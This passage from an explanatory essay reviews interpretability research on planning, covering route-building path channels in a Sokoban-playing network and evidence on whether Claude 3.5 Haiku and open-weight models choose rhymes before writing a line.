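- When the researchers replaced a loop with the same number of steps standing still, the network followed its original path for at least the next 30 steps in 60% or more of the levels.

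The team also retrained the network with an option to stand still, which carried a smaller penalty than moving. As that penalty shrank, the network stood still more often, but the total number of steps it spent looping or standing still stayed about the same. That is what we'd expect if training rewards the network for delaying. Some loops are probably mistakes, since a minority remained after every intervention.

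Extra time helps the network mostly by preventing premature pushes. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) looked at levels that the network could solve only with six extra steps. Without those steps, it placed its first box about four steps too early.

### When the plans appear during training

Bush and colleagues saved a copy of their network every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. For each copy, they measured how well probes could read the arrows and how many more levels the network solved if it first stood still for five steps. The two were strongly correlated, and the extra time produced reliable gains only once the arrows were readable.

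This is weaker evidence than the steering results, because almost everything about a network improves early in training, so many unrelated abilities would be correlated. The copies that solved more levels with extra time were also the ones whose arrows improved during that time. This strengthens the evidence somewhat, since it would be less expected if the arrows had nothing to do with the gain.

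### How the network builds a route

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) then examined the weights that produce the arrows and found that they could read the plan without probes. Each layer's 32 numbers per square form 32 grids, called channels. Many of these, which the researchers call path channels, represent movement in a single direction. If the value for a square is high in a "box right" channel, the network will push a box right from that square. Some path channels represent moves up to about ten steps ahead, and others represent moves between about ten and fifty steps ahead.

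Two boxes may cross the same square at different times and in different directions, which is a problem when plans are drawn as arrows. Keeping the two time ranges separate solves this. A long-term channel holds the later push until the earlier one is over, then passes it to a short-term channel.

The small level below shows how the network fills in these channels. P is the player, B the box, T the target and # a wall. An arrow shows the direction a box on that square would move.

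```
Level       Start       Extension   Pruning
######      ######      ######      ######
#....#      #....#      #....#      #....#
#PB..#      #.→..#      #.→→↓#      #.→→↓#
#.##.#      #.##↓#      #.##↓#      #.##↓#
#...T#      #..→T#      #→→→T#      #...T#
######      ######      ######      ######
```

The drawing is simplified, since the network holds a number where the drawing has an arrow, and the routes can overshoot before they settle. The process has four main parts:

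1. **Start.** The first weights to process the picture respond to boxes and targets. They activate arrows leading away from the box and arrows leading into the target.
2. **Extension.** Small tables of weights, called kernels, lengthen each route by about one square at a time. Forward kernels continue a route from the box, and backward kernels trace a route back from the target. Other, weaker kernels add turns, so the network prefers to continue straight ahead while it can.
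3. **Pruning.** Walls produce negative values in the path channels. The same kernels spread these values back along the route that led to the wall and so erase it. In the example, a box can't reach the target along the bottom row, because the player would have to stand inside the left-hand wall to start pushing it.
4. **Competition.** If a box could go in two directions from the same square, the short-term channels for those directions suppress each other. A small advantage for one of them grows until the other disappears.

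A simplified formula shows how the same kernels can both extend and erase a route. Let *R*(*x*) be the value for pushing right at position *x* in a row. After one update, it becomes roughly

*R*′(*x*) = *aR*(*x* − 1) + *bR*(*x* + 1) + *s*(*x*),

where *a* is the strength of the forward kernel, *b* is the strength of the backward kernel, and *s*(*x*) is the signal from any wall, box or target nearby. Both *a* and *b* are positive. A positive value next to the target therefore spreads left through *b*, one square per update. When the route reaches the wall at the left end, *s* makes the value there negative, and *a* carries the negative value back to the right.

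The network works from boxes and targets at the same time, so the researchers describe the process as bidirectional search. Bush and colleagues had already suggested this after watching decoded routes grow from both ends and meet in the middle. The kernels also contain part of a transition model, which represents how each action changes the situation. For example, a forward kernel for "right" encodes that pushing a box right moves it one square in that direction. The network learned this without being trained to predict the next board.

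Other channels turn the routes into moves by picking out the planned direction at the player's current square and passing it to the output. Editing the last set of these channels made the player take a different action 99.7% of the time. Edits to the box channels worked 86.3% of the time.

### Erasing the plan and making it longer

Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) classified 59 of the network's 96 channels as path channels and 37 as other channels. To test how much the network relies on the path channels, they set those channels' stored values to zero and let the network recompute them from the current picture. This removes the information the channels had stored but keeps their immediate response to the board.

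| Channels whose memory was erased | Fall in solve rate on medium levels (%) |
|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6 |
| A random 37 of the path channels | 41.3 |
| The 37 other channels | 10.5 |

The random selection shows that the difference isn't just due to the number of channels. The 10.5% fall shows that the classification is imperfect or that the other channels store something useful. The team couldn't find a clear meaning for 21 of them.

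The kernels also helped the researchers diagnose and fix a failure. The network had trained on 10 × 10 boards, counting the outer walls. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) had made it work on larger boards by replacing its final stage, which accepts only one board size, with a small probe that reads the next move. But the network still failed some simple levels with long routes. On a 40 × 40 level, the values in the path channels faded after 10 to 15 squares, so the routes from the box and the target never met.

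When Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) multiplied the kernels that maintain and extend the routes by 1.2, the values travelled further and the network solved the level. (The main text of their paper gives the factor as 1.4, but the appendix gives 1.2 and reports that at 1.4 the plan got stuck in a loop.) Multiplying all the network's weights didn't work as well. These results are good evidence that the researchers understand what these kernels do, because they used their account to predict which change would help. On much larger levels, the routes still fade.

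The same structures appeared in four other DRC networks that the team trained from different random starting points, although the competition between directions was clear in most but not all of them. Other designs have received less attention. Bush and colleagues found readable arrows in a 24-layer Sokoban network with no memory between moves, and they could steer the network. The plan for the boxes was easiest to read around the tenth layer and the plan for the player around the sixteenth, as though the network computed the pushes before the walking.

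All of this work benefits from a close match between the network and the game. The network has a position for every square, and a move in Sokoban affects only neighbouring squares. A plan may be much harder to find in a system without this kind of spatial layout.

### Does the network evaluate its plans?

Bush and colleagues' definition also requires an agent to evaluate its plans by predicting their consequences. The evidence that the network does this is more mixed than the evidence that it has plans and follows them. Much of the evidence for evaluation comes from examples that the researchers chose and inspected.

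In one of these examples, the decoded route at first takes a box down a short corridor, which would block the player's way to another box. After a few ticks, the route changes to a longer one that leaves the corridor open. In another example, the network at first routes two boxes to the same target, then redirects the box that has an alternative. When the researchers added a wall in the middle of a planned route, the network found a way around it. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the network sometimes kept to its old route.

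Bush and colleagues interpret such changes as the network recognising that a plan won't work. But a short route will often appear before a long one simply because it takes fewer updates to complete. If it then disappears, the examples can't tell us whether the network predicted a bad outcome or some simpler process removed the route. That question needs interventions, and researchers have tested some parts of the process this way:

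| Part of evaluation | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Abandoning a route that runs into a wall | Causal, on selected moments from 512 levels |
| Choosing between two routes for one box | Causal on single constructed levels, with matching weights in most of the networks examined |
| Holding back a push that would block a later part of the plan | Partly causal, on 200 handcrafted levels |
| Redirecting a box when two are heading for one target | Inspected examples |

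The first of these has the most direct support. Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) collected moments at which part of a route lost more than half its strength in one step, just after the value at a neighbouring square had turned negative. They then made that value positive. This prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels and 48.9% in the short-term channels. They suggest that the short-term figure is lower because negative values there have other uses, including the competition between directions. In the level they studied most closely, the same change led the network to draw a route through a wall.

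To study how routes compete, the team built a level with two equally good routes to the target. Normally one route soon suppressed the other. When the team deleted the kernels connecting the "down" and "right" channels, both routes remained active. This shows that the kernels settle the choice in that level, but the team didn't measure how often the kernels do this in ordinary play.

To study blocked corridors, Bush and colleagues made 200 levels like the ones with a tempting target at the entrance. Without extra time, the network solved none of them. The researchers then added a single arrow representing the player's later step into the corridor, and the network could solve levels it had always failed, still without extra time. The player's later path therefore affects whether the network makes the tempting push. But the researchers supplied that part of the path, so the experiment doesn't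 show how the network detects the conflict when it has to find the path unaided.

Even where evaluation is causal, it doesn't look much like calculating each plan's value and picking the highest. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) looked for a representation of each plan's value and found none. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't search in the sense of generating several plans and comparing their predicted outcomes. Later work weakens that conclusion by showing that the network sometimes represents two competing routes at once and keeps one. A route's strength also works a little like an estimate of its value, because targets raise it and obstacles lower it.

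But route strength is a poor measure of what the training rewarded. Each step loses points, so a shorter route should have a higher value. Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) tested this by starting the network with two partly drawn routes to the same target, one 13 squares long and the other 7. When both were two squares short of completion, the network chose the longer one, which arrived with a stronger activation. When the longer route was three squares short and the shorter one was two squares short, it chose the shorter. The network usually takes short routes because they connect sooner, and this process doesn't add up the points lost along each route.

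The team nevertheless presents the network as an example of a trained network that is itself an optimizer, a possibility Hubinger and colleagues had described. That seems too strong if an optimizer must explicitly represent the objective it uses to score its options. The experiments support the narrower claim that the network generates possible routes, discards some that fail and acts on those that remain. They don't yet explain how it selects which box to move next, or why moving the player one square can change the whole plan.

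## Does Claude 3.5 Haiku choose a rhyme before writing the line?

Lindsey and colleagues worked backwards from the end of the carrot couplet to find what had led Claude 3.5 Haiku to write "rabbit", because a language model has no grid of squares where researchers can expect to find a route. According to *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic's summary of the research, the team expected the model to improvise and had set out to show that it didn't plan.

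"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that the model represents "rabbit" and "habit" before the second line begins, and that these representations affect both the last word and the words leading up to it. This is good evidence that the model represents possible endings in advance, but much weaker evidence that it has already chosen one.

### Tracing "rabbit" back to the line break

Claude 3.5 Haiku has attention layers and layers of neurons, which process each position separately. The tracing method replaces these neurons with a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that the team trained to reproduce what the neurons compute. The transcoder has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at a typical position.

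With features in place of neurons, the team could calculate how much each feature contributed to later ones. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues define the contribution of a feature *s* to a later feature *t* as

*A<sub>s→t</sub>* = *a<sub>s</sub>* *w<sub>s→t</sub>*,

where *a<sub>s</sub>* is the activation of *s* and *w<sub>s→t</sub>* is the strength of the connection on that prompt. An attribution graph is a map of these contributions, from the words of the prompt to the output. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so the researchers discard the minor ones and group related features by hand.

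For the word "rabbit", the graph shows this sequence:

1. Features at "it", the end of the first line, activate features for words that rhyme with "eet", "it" or "et".
2. The rhyme features activate features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break.
3. The "rabbit" features at the line break activate features at "starving" that promote "rabbit" as the next word.

The "rabbit" features seem to be ordinary ones that also respond when the model reads the word. Finding them at the line break is therefore not enough to show that the model planned the ending, since the word "carrot" alone might have activated them. The "habit" features are harder to explain this way, because "habit" rhymes with "grab it" but has nothing to do with carrots.

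The transcoder's reconstruction of the neurons' output had a normalised error of 21.7%. The team adds the missing part back as unexplained terms, so the stand-in produces the same output as the model on the prompt being studied, but it may compute that output differently. Ameisen and colleagues tested the method on 20 prompts by switching off features and measuring the effect on others. The graphs' predictions had a correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects. In broader tests, changes to the stand-in had much the same effects one layer later as they did in the original model, but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

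The graph also takes the model's attention as given. It shows that information from the line break reached "starving", but not why the model attended to the line break at that point. This leaves out part of the mechanism, because the model has to retrieve a plan made at the line break in order to use it.

### Changing the ending

Lindsey and colleagues therefore tested the explanation drawn from the graph by intervening on Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. They changed features at the line break in two kinds of experiment. In one, they supplied the second line as far as "His hunger was like a starving" and measured what came next. In the other, they let the model write the whole line, 500 times for each intervention. The table gives the most common endings they report.

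| Change at the line break | After "like a starving" (%) | Whole line written anew (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | rabbit 81, habit 19 | habit 34, it 34, rabbit 22 |
| Suppress "rabbit" | habit 95, rabbit 2 | it 44, habit 26, rabbit 2 |
| Suppress "rabbit" and "habit" | crab, it 7; rat 6 | it 30, gift 1 |
| Suppress both and inject "green" | green 17, gremlin green 14 | green 73, sheen 3 |
| Suppress the "it" rhyme | jaguar 35, cobra 21 | blabber 5, grabber 4 |
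| Suppress the "it" rhyme and inject an "ee" rhyme | chimpanzee 42, flea 10 | glee 14, see 5 |

The middle column is strong evidence for the forward condition, which requires an early representation to cause a later output. When the team suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model almost always wrote "habit", even though "like a starving habit" makes little sense. When they suppressed the rhyme, the model wrote "jaguar" or "cobra", which suit the sentence but don't rhyme. When they supplied a different rhyme, the model wrote the name of an animal that fit it.

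The rhyme experiments alone would also fit a simpler process in which the model stores only a sound at the line break and picks a word when it reaches the end. The "rabbit" experiment counts against that, because removing one particular word changed the ending even though the rhyme was still available.

The interventions were strong. The team suppressed features by setting them to −10 or −15 times their original activation, and injected new ones at 5 to 15 times a reference level. Ameisen and colleagues call their choice of strengths somewhat ad hoc. They say they often need negative values to change the output meaningfully, and they suspect that their interventions capture the mechanisms only partially. They typically try several ranges of layers and use the one with the largest effect. Lindsey and colleagues don't report what happens to the couplet if they only set the "rabbit" features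 to zero, which would better test how much the model normally relies on them.

Changes in the output are still more informative than changes in other features. When the team suppressed the rhyme features, the "rabbit" and "habit" features fell below 10% of their original activity. This agrees with the graph, but Ameisen and colleagues point out that the method almost guarantees agreement on direct connections between features. A stronger test is whether later effects, including the model's choice of words, also match the graph.

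### Why only the line break?

If the model planned at the line break, changing the planned word there should affect the rhyme more than changing it elsewhere. The team tested this by suppressing "rabbit" and "habit" and injecting "green" at one position after another. Only the intervention at the line break made the model more likely to write "green".

*Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) later tested the finding on open models. It explains that the case for planning depends on this position, because a representation found just before the rhyme would also fit improvisation.

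The position test shows where the model gets the word from in this couplet, but not that a plan could work only from that position. The "rabbit" and "habit" features were active only at the line break, so elsewhere there was nothing to suppress, and injecting "green" had to change the last word by itself. The method also keeps the model's attention as it was before the intervention. If the model was attending to the line break when it chose its last word, it may have had little chance to pick up a "green" injected elsewhere. Lindsey and colleagues also give no steering strength for this test.

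### Does the model write towards the rhyme?

To find out whether the planned word affects more than the line's ending, the team made a second attribution graph for the word "like". The same "rabbit" features appeared in it and promoted features for comparisons that end in a noun, which made "like" more probable.

The team then gave the model "His hunger was" and suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break. The model continued with "a powerful habit" instead of "like a starving rabbit". This is close to what the backward condition requires, because the earlier words changed to suit the new ending, and "His hunger was a powerful" makes sense with "habit" but not with "rabbit".

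The 500 rewritten lines show a more complicated pattern than this example. Suppressing "rabbit" almost eliminated it as an ending, but "habit" also became less common, falling from 34% to 26%. Lines ending in "it" rose from 34% to 44%, and the rest of the difference was spread over many rarer endings. So "habit" isn't simply the model's backup when "rabbit" is suppressed. Some of the original "habit" lines may have depended on the idea of a rabbit, as "A rabbit's most desired habit" clearly does.

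The "green" lines are better evidence that the model can write towards an ending. It ended 73% of them with "green", and the examples make sense, such as "evaded the farmer, so youthful and green". But the team judged this from sample lines and didn't measure whether the earlier words made "green" more likely, which the test in *What's the plan?* would measure.

Lindsey and colleagues also injected "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems. The model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. For example, a poem began "Boxes of books, a reader's delight". Its next line originally ended in "a bibliophile's might", but with "rabbit" injected it became "Filled with stories that make pages hop and bounce like a rabbit". (One of the listed successes for "rabbit" actually ends in "hare", so the count may include near misses.)

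This experiment shows that the mechanism isn't limited to the carrot poem. It doesn't show that the model had planned an ending in 70% of the poems, because the researchers supplied the endings themselves. When they looked for words the model had planned on its own, they found them in about half of the poems they investigated. They suggest that the transcoder may lack features for the planned words in the other half, or that the model may not always plan, but the study can't determine which explanation is right.

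### Two candidates, but how does the model choose?

Lindsey and colleagues argue that because the model represents both "habit" and "rabbit", only one of which can end the line, it is considering alternatives rather than just predicting its own output. That doesn't quite follow, since a system that was merely uncertain about the ending would also represent both. The interventions show that these representations are more than a forecast, because changing them changes the line.

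Having two candidate rhymes also makes the model's process more like search. The study provides evidence that the model generates several options, but it doesn't identify a process that compares "rabbit" with "habit" or explain how the model chooses between them.

The model may not choose a rhyme at the line break. The line ended in "rabbit" when the team always took the most probable next word, but "habit" was the more common ending when they sampled lines at random according to the model's probabilities. The model's activations at the line break are the same in both cases because it has processed the same text, so whatever it represents there must leave both endings open.

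One possibility is that each candidate rhyme makes the words that lead to it more likely, and the first few words chosen then determine the ending. If the program happens to pick "like", "rabbit" becomes more likely, and its probability is 81% by "like a starving". If the program picks "a", the line may become "a powerful habit". The model would then be preparing for both endings, and the random selection of words would partly determine which one it writes. Researchers could test this by tracking the influence of both sets of features after every word.

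A third of the original lines ended in "it", as in "A tasty treat, he was gonna stab it". Lindsey and colleagues report no planned-word features for these endings. When they suppressed both "rabbit" and "habit", 30% of lines still ended in "it". The model may have planned these endings in a way that the transcoder missed, or it may have improvised them.

Claude 3.5 Haiku narrows down its rhymes before writing this line, but probably doesn't commit to one. The team also doubts that the same arrangement could support more complicated plans. A model can represent two possible words by activating a feature for each, but it can't have a ready-made feature for every complex plan, so it would presumably have to combine features in a way researchers don't yet understand.

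### The same couplet in a newer model

Anthropic has since used a different method to find "rabbit" in the activations of Claude Opus 4.6, a larger and more recent model, before it writes the line. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe an activation in ordinary language and another to try to reconstruct the activation from that description. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* reports that these descriptions show Opus 4.6 planning to end its line with "rabbit". According to the commentary *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, the team reused the carrot couplet and took the activations from the line break.

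This suggests that the original result wasn't just a product of the transcoder. But the model that writes the descriptions, like a powerful probe, could work out the rhyme itself. It starts as a copy of Opus 4.6, so it could infer the rhyme if the activation contained information about the carrot and "grab it". The couplet had also been public since March 2025, so a model trained after that might have memorized the ending.

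## Do other language models choose rhymes in advance?

Four studies have looked for rhyme planning in models with publicly available weights, and they appear to reach different answers. *What's the plan?* describes implicit planning as universal, even among models with a billion parameters. Nainani and colleagues found no planning when Gemma 2 2B completed the carrot couplet. In Qwen3 models, Hanna and Ameisen found that an early representation of the rhyme affects the line's ending but doesn't make the rest of the line fit it. Ma and Rui found only one model out of 14 that uses a rhyme stored at the line break.

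| Study | Models | Main intervention | Material |
|---|---|---|---|
| *What's the plan?* | 23 Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, 1 to 32 billion parameters | Steering towards another rhyme family | 20 test lines for each of ten rhyme families, 50 outputs per line |
| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | Suppressing groups of features | The carrot couplet |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Five Qwen3 models, 0.6 to 14 billion parameters | Suppressing the old rhyme's features and strengthening the new one's | A set of 985 first lines |
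| Ma and Rui | 14 Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models, 0.6 to 70 billion parameters | Patching the last word or the line break | Five pairs of first lines, 20 outputs per pair |

The results conflict less than these summaries suggest. Many of the models seem to attend to the end of the first line when they produce the rhyming word. Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B also represent the rhyme sound at the line break and use that representation to produce the rhyme. There is only weak evidence that any of these models represents a particular word that early, as Claude 3.5 Haiku does with "rabbit" and "habit".

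### Changing the rhyme at the last word

The simplest way to redirect a rhyme is to intervene on the last word of the first line. For *What's the plan?*, the researchers collected 85 training lines for each rhyme family. To steer from -ing to -ight, they averaged a model's activations at the last word over each family's lines and took the difference:

*v* = *h̄*<sub>ight</sub> − *h̄*<sub>ing</sub>.

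They then added 1.5*v* at the last word of a new line, in whichever layer worked best, and let the model continue. After "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing", Gemma 2 9B normally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing", but with steering it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". In most of the 23 models, the new rhyme appeared about as often as the correct rhyme did without steering.

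Patching the last word has a similar effect. When Ma and Rui replaced its activations in every layer with those from a line with a different rhyme, 76% of Qwen3 32B's outputs and 85% of Gemma 3 27B's switched to the new rhyme. The two smallest Qwen3 models switched in only 1% and 15% of cases.

Comparisons between models are rough because the same steering multiplier can have different effects in different models. *Planning or Improvisation?* repeated the steering on three of the 23 models and found average differences whose lengths ranged from 4 to 116. In Llama 3.2 3B, the share of couplets that rhymed fell from 60% to 30%, in line with the original result. In Gemma 2 2B, slightly weaker steering raised that share by 20 percentage points.

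A bigger problem is that these interventions may only replace the cue, as patching "fright" can in a model that improvises. Hanna and Ameisen traced how the larger Qwen3 models produce a rhyme and found that they begin the second line with little preparation for it. Near the end of that line, features that usually respond two to four tokens before a line break become active. Attention heads then attend to the end of the first line and copy its sound to the current position. When the researchers stopped five of these heads from attending there, many couplets no longer rhymed.

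### The rhyme at the line break

Intervening at the line break avoids much of this problem, since the original rhyme word stays in the text and the model can still use it. Ma and Rui used pairs of first lines that end in near-synonyms, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the same line ending in "fear". These pairs control well for meaning, so if a patch makes the second line end in "appear" instead of "night", a change of topic is unlikely to be the reason.

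In Gemma 3 27B, replacing the line break's activations in layer 33 redirected 63% of outputs to the new rhyme. Replacing the last word's activations worked in the early layers but lost most of its effect around layer 30, where replacing the line break's activations began to work. So the model seems to copy the rhyme to the line break at about this depth and use the copy from then on. In the other 13 models, replacing the line break's activations in every layer at once redirected at most 7% of outputs.

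The 63% figure is imprecise because it comes from only five pairs of lines, with rates ranging from 40% to 90%. However, Ma and Rui also tried steering at the line break, using ten rhymes and 100 training lines for each. In Gemma 3 27B, steering between layers 30 and 40 redirected 85 to 95% of outputs, but steering had almost no effect in Qwen3 32B or Llama 3.1 70B. The difference between the models therefore seems reliable, though its exact size is uncertain.

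In Gemma 3 27B, a few attention heads copy most of the rhyme information from the rhyme word to the line break. Ma and Rui took the five heads that attend most strongly from the line break to the rhyme word. They computed what these heads would output at the line break if only the rhyme word's activations had changed, and substituted those outputs. This redirected 57% of the couplets, about 90% of the effect of replacing everything at the line break. Doing the same with random sets of heads had no effect.

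*What's the plan?* describes the next stage of a similar process in Gemma 2 9B, where two heads carry the rhyme from the end of the first line into the second. The researchers steered at the line break and recorded the two heads' activations, then removed the steering and patched in only those activations. In four examples, this recovered between 59% and 93% of the steering's effect on the next word.

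Ma and Rui couldn't rule out that the line break matters only when a researcher inserts a rhyme there. Another experiment in *What's the plan?* makes this less likely for Gemma 3 27B. The researchers blocked attention to the last word, to the line break, or to both. The model still rhymed well when they blocked either one, but poorly when they blocked both. The line break can therefore supply a rhyme that the model put there itself. The model can also rhyme by using the last word without the line break, so even this model doesn't depend entirely on the line break.

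In the largest Qwen3 and Llama models, Ma and Rui's probes could also decode the coming rhyme from activations at the line break, but patching suggested that the models made almost no use of that information there.

### Do the line-break results conflict?

Ma and Rui say that only Gemma 3 27B relies on the line break, whereas *What's the plan?* reports strong effects there in both Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 2 9B. These findings are compatible because Ma and Rui didn't test any Gemma 2 models, and the two studies agree where they overlap.

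The most recent replications concern smaller models. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) originally reported finding Haiku's planning site in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The prompts stopped just before the rhyme word, as in "And found a hidden passage". Injecting a feature for "around" at the last position raised that word's probability from about 0.00000005 to 0.457, and injecting it anywhere else had almost no effect. But that position was the end of the prompt, not the line break. In a revised version from July 2026, Jacopin corrects the claim and reports that the line break has no causal effect on the rhyme in these models.

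In *Planning or Improvisation?*, published in September 2026, Jacopin let the models write the whole line. Steering Gemma 2 2B towards "around" at the line break made "around" the *first* word in 703 of 720 lines. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out", which still ends on the original rhyme with "about".

With steering, the number of lines with the target rhyme fell from 20 to 4, excluding lines that already contained "around" before the last word. Those lines might just have repeated the sound of "around". Including them would have been misleading, because the count would then have risen from 21 to 38.

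Jacopin chose the features because they promote particular words, so they may be better at affecting the next token than at revealing a plan. A further experiment avoided this problem by using no features. It used pairs of poems that were identical up to the line break except for the last word before it, which set a different rhyme. Everything Gemma 2 2B had computed at the line break in one poem was replaced with what it had computed there in the other. The other poem's rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the patch. The experiment was large enough to detect a rate of about 1.4%.

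The table compares the results for interventions at the line break. Ma and Rui's percentages are for replacing the activations in every layer.

| Model | *What's the plan?*: steering | Ma and Rui: patching | *Planning or Improvisation?*: patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Little effect | No test | 0.9%, against 0.3% without the patch |
| Gemma 2 9B | Strong effect | No test | No test |
| Gemma 3 27B | Strong effect | 67% | No test |
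| Qwen3 14B | Little effect | 7% | No test |
| Qwen3 32B | Little effect | 1% | No test |

Size alone doesn't explain this pattern, since Gemma 2 9B uses the line break and Llama 3.1 70B apparently doesn't. Nobody has shown what in the design or training of the two Gemma models causes it. All the models in the table are much less capable than the strongest ones in use in December 2026, so their results are a poor guide to how common the mechanism is now.

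### A rhyme to match or a word to reach

Even a rhyme represented at the line break may not be a goal in the full sense. A model that stores only the sound -ight has a constraint that dozens of words would satisfy, whereas a model that has already selected "night" has a goal state. The two are easy to confuse because both concern the end of an unwritten line.

A representation of a specific rhyme word is better evidence of planning than a representation of the rhyme sound, because the sound is already present in the first line. The same activation could represent that the first line ended in "-ight" or that the next line should, so it is hard to tell a memory of the cue from preparation for the rhyme. The first line doesn't determine the specific word, since a line ending in "tight" could be followed by one ending in "night" or "light".

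One observation suggests that Gemma 2 9B stores more than a memory of the cue. *What's the plan?* identifies a feature that responds to words rhyming with "night". In a sample of 100 couplets with that rhyme, it was also active at the line break after the first line, but not after the second. Both lines end in the same sound, so a feature that only recorded the last sound should be active at both line breaks. This feature seems to be active at a line break only when a rhyme is still to come. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B responds to the words but not to the line break, which fits the failure of steering there.

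These findings still don't show that the models have chosen a particular word. Ma and Rui count any ending with the right rhyme as a success in their patching experiments. The features Hanna and Ameisen found are even less specific, since Qwen3 represents a rhyme such as -ayed with separate features for the vowel and the final consonant.

*What's the plan?* also tested steering towards single words. After "The forest path seemed to shrink quite tight", the researchers steered the models towards "night" or "light" at the line break. This changed the probability of a word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B. The Gemma 3 27B result is the best evidence so far that an open model can represent a particular rhyme word in advance.

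The steering experiment isn't strong evidence of planning, though. The researchers calculated the steering direction from a handful of first lines that strongly suggested either "night" or "light". The two sets of lines probably differ in subject matter too, so steering may have changed the subject of the second line instead of its planned ending. The researchers document the experiment for only one test line. They also suggest that planning for specific words may emerge in larger models.

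Nainani and colleagues' criteria require a feature that promotes a specific future word. When they gave the carrot line to the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B, it wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". No group of features at any point in that line both promoted a later word and influenced the words leading to it.

About 26,000 feature activations together accounted for most of the model's preference for "habit". Some of these features respond to sounds, and others to expressions of compulsion such as "had to grab" and "must". Features that promote "habit" affected the output only at the last step, and suppressing them didn't change the earlier words. A sound and a theme seem to have combined at the end of the line to produce a word that suited both.

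This is a plausible account of improvisation, but a single couplet can't show how the model usually rhymes. The features also came from the base version of the model and covered only part of its computation. A model that stored only the sound "-abit" could fail the test if no single feature promoted "habit" strongly enough. Jacopin's patching experiment has none of these limitations, though it used the base version of Gemma 2 2B. Together, the two studies are fairly good evidence that this model doesn't choose its rhymes at the line break.

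Qwen3 14B may sometimes choose a word slightly earlier. In a small minority of its couplets, Hanna and Ameisen found features for a specific rhyme word that were active before the model wrote it. For example, a "night" feature was active before the model completed "in the night". These features look like plans for a short phrase, which the model may form only when the line is nearly finished.

### Does the line prepare for its rhyme?

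Studies disagree most sharply about the backward condition. *What's the plan?* reports that the words before the rhyme lead up to it in all 23 models, while Hanna and Ameisen found little sign of this in Qwen3. Both studies tested Qwen3 8B and 14B, so a difference in models can't explain the whole disagreement.

Each study removes the rhyme word from a finished couplet and has the model supply a new one. But they leave the model with different information:

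| Step | *What's the plan?* | Hanna and Ameisen |
|---|---|---|
| Write the second line | With steering towards a new rhyme | With steering towards a new rhyme |
| Remove the last word | Yes | Yes |
| Remove the first line | Yes | No |
| Continue steering while the model supplies a last word | No | Yes |
| Count | Words with the new rhyme | Words with the new rhyme |
| Compare with | Lines the model wrote for that rhyme without steering | The original second line, completed under the same steering |
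| Result | Similar rates for most models | Similar rates for both lines |

Suppose steering towards -ain makes a model write "And stood for years, enduring sun and rain" instead of "And stood for years, enduring every trick". The test in *What's the plan?* leaves out the first line and gives the model only "And stood for years, enduring sun and". If the model still writes "rain", the wording of the second line must have made that word likely, since there is no first line to rhyme with.

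In Hanna and Ameisen's version, the model can still read the first line, and the steering still pushes it toward words ending in -ain. It might therefore write a word such as "pain" after "enduring every" just as readily as it writes "rain" after "enduring sun and". The test measures whether suitable wording helps *in addition* to the steering, which is harder to detect.

The negative result is still informative. Steering produced an exact rhyme with the new sound only about 40% of the time in the larger models, so better wording could have raised the rate considerably. If the models had been preparing strongly for the new rhyme, the altered lines should have done better than the originals.

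Hanna and Ameisen also turned the steering off and measured how often the model produced the original rhyme. It did so after nearly all of the original lines but only about 60% of the altered ones. The researchers had selected couplets that rhymed, which almost guaranteed a high score for the original lines, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that those lines prepared for the rhyme.

The positive result from *What's the plan?* also has weaknesses. The study estimates chance from how often rhymes from the *other* families appear, and unsteered lines beat this baseline in every model. But lines can beat it without the model preparing a rhyme. First lines that end in "night", "light" or "bright" are often about darkness or the sky, and a second line on the same subject tends to end in one of those words.

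Steering could produce the same bias, because the average difference between -ight lines and -ing lines includes differences in subject matter as well as sound. The researchers replaced the training lines for some rhyme families because too many ended in the same word, but this wouldn't remove every shared theme. Near-synonyms such as Ma and Rui's "fright" and "fear" would be a better control, although Ma and Rui didn't measure whether the second line suited its new rhyme. Their prompts also supplied that line's first three words, such as "and hoped that", which left the model less room to prepare.

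In these examples, the preparation happens late in the line. The two versions of the brick couplet are identical up to "enduring", so only "sun and" prepares for "rain". In Gemma 2 9B, the two heads that carry the rhyme usually affect the next word only near the end of the line. In Hanna and Ameisen's account, Qwen3 also retrieves the sound near the end.

A model could pass the test in *What's the plan?* by choosing the rhyme three words before the end of the line and setting up a short phrase that leads to it, even if it hadn't represented the rhyme when it began the line. This probably explains some of the disagreement, and it makes the finding of "universal" planning much weaker than it sounds.

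Changes in the words before a rhyme are weaker evidence of planning than they seem, because steering can change a line without preparing it for the new rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen found that steering made Qwen3 8B and 14B depart from their original lines sooner than random sampling did, but the new words didn't make the new rhyme more likely. When Jacopin steered Gemma 2 2B towards "around", the line's first word almost always changed, but its rhyme didn't change to match.

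### A test that could settle it

A shared experiment could combine the best parts of these studies:

1. **Use matched first lines.** Several hundred pairs would be identical except for the last word, with near-synonyms that call for different rhymes. The same pairs would go to Gemma 2 9B, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 14B and some larger, more recent models.
2. **Patch only the line break.** Replacing its activations with those from the other line avoids artificial steering strengths and leaves the original rhyme word in place. The model would then write the whole second line. As a control, the researchers would also patch from a line that ends in a different word with the *same* rhyme.
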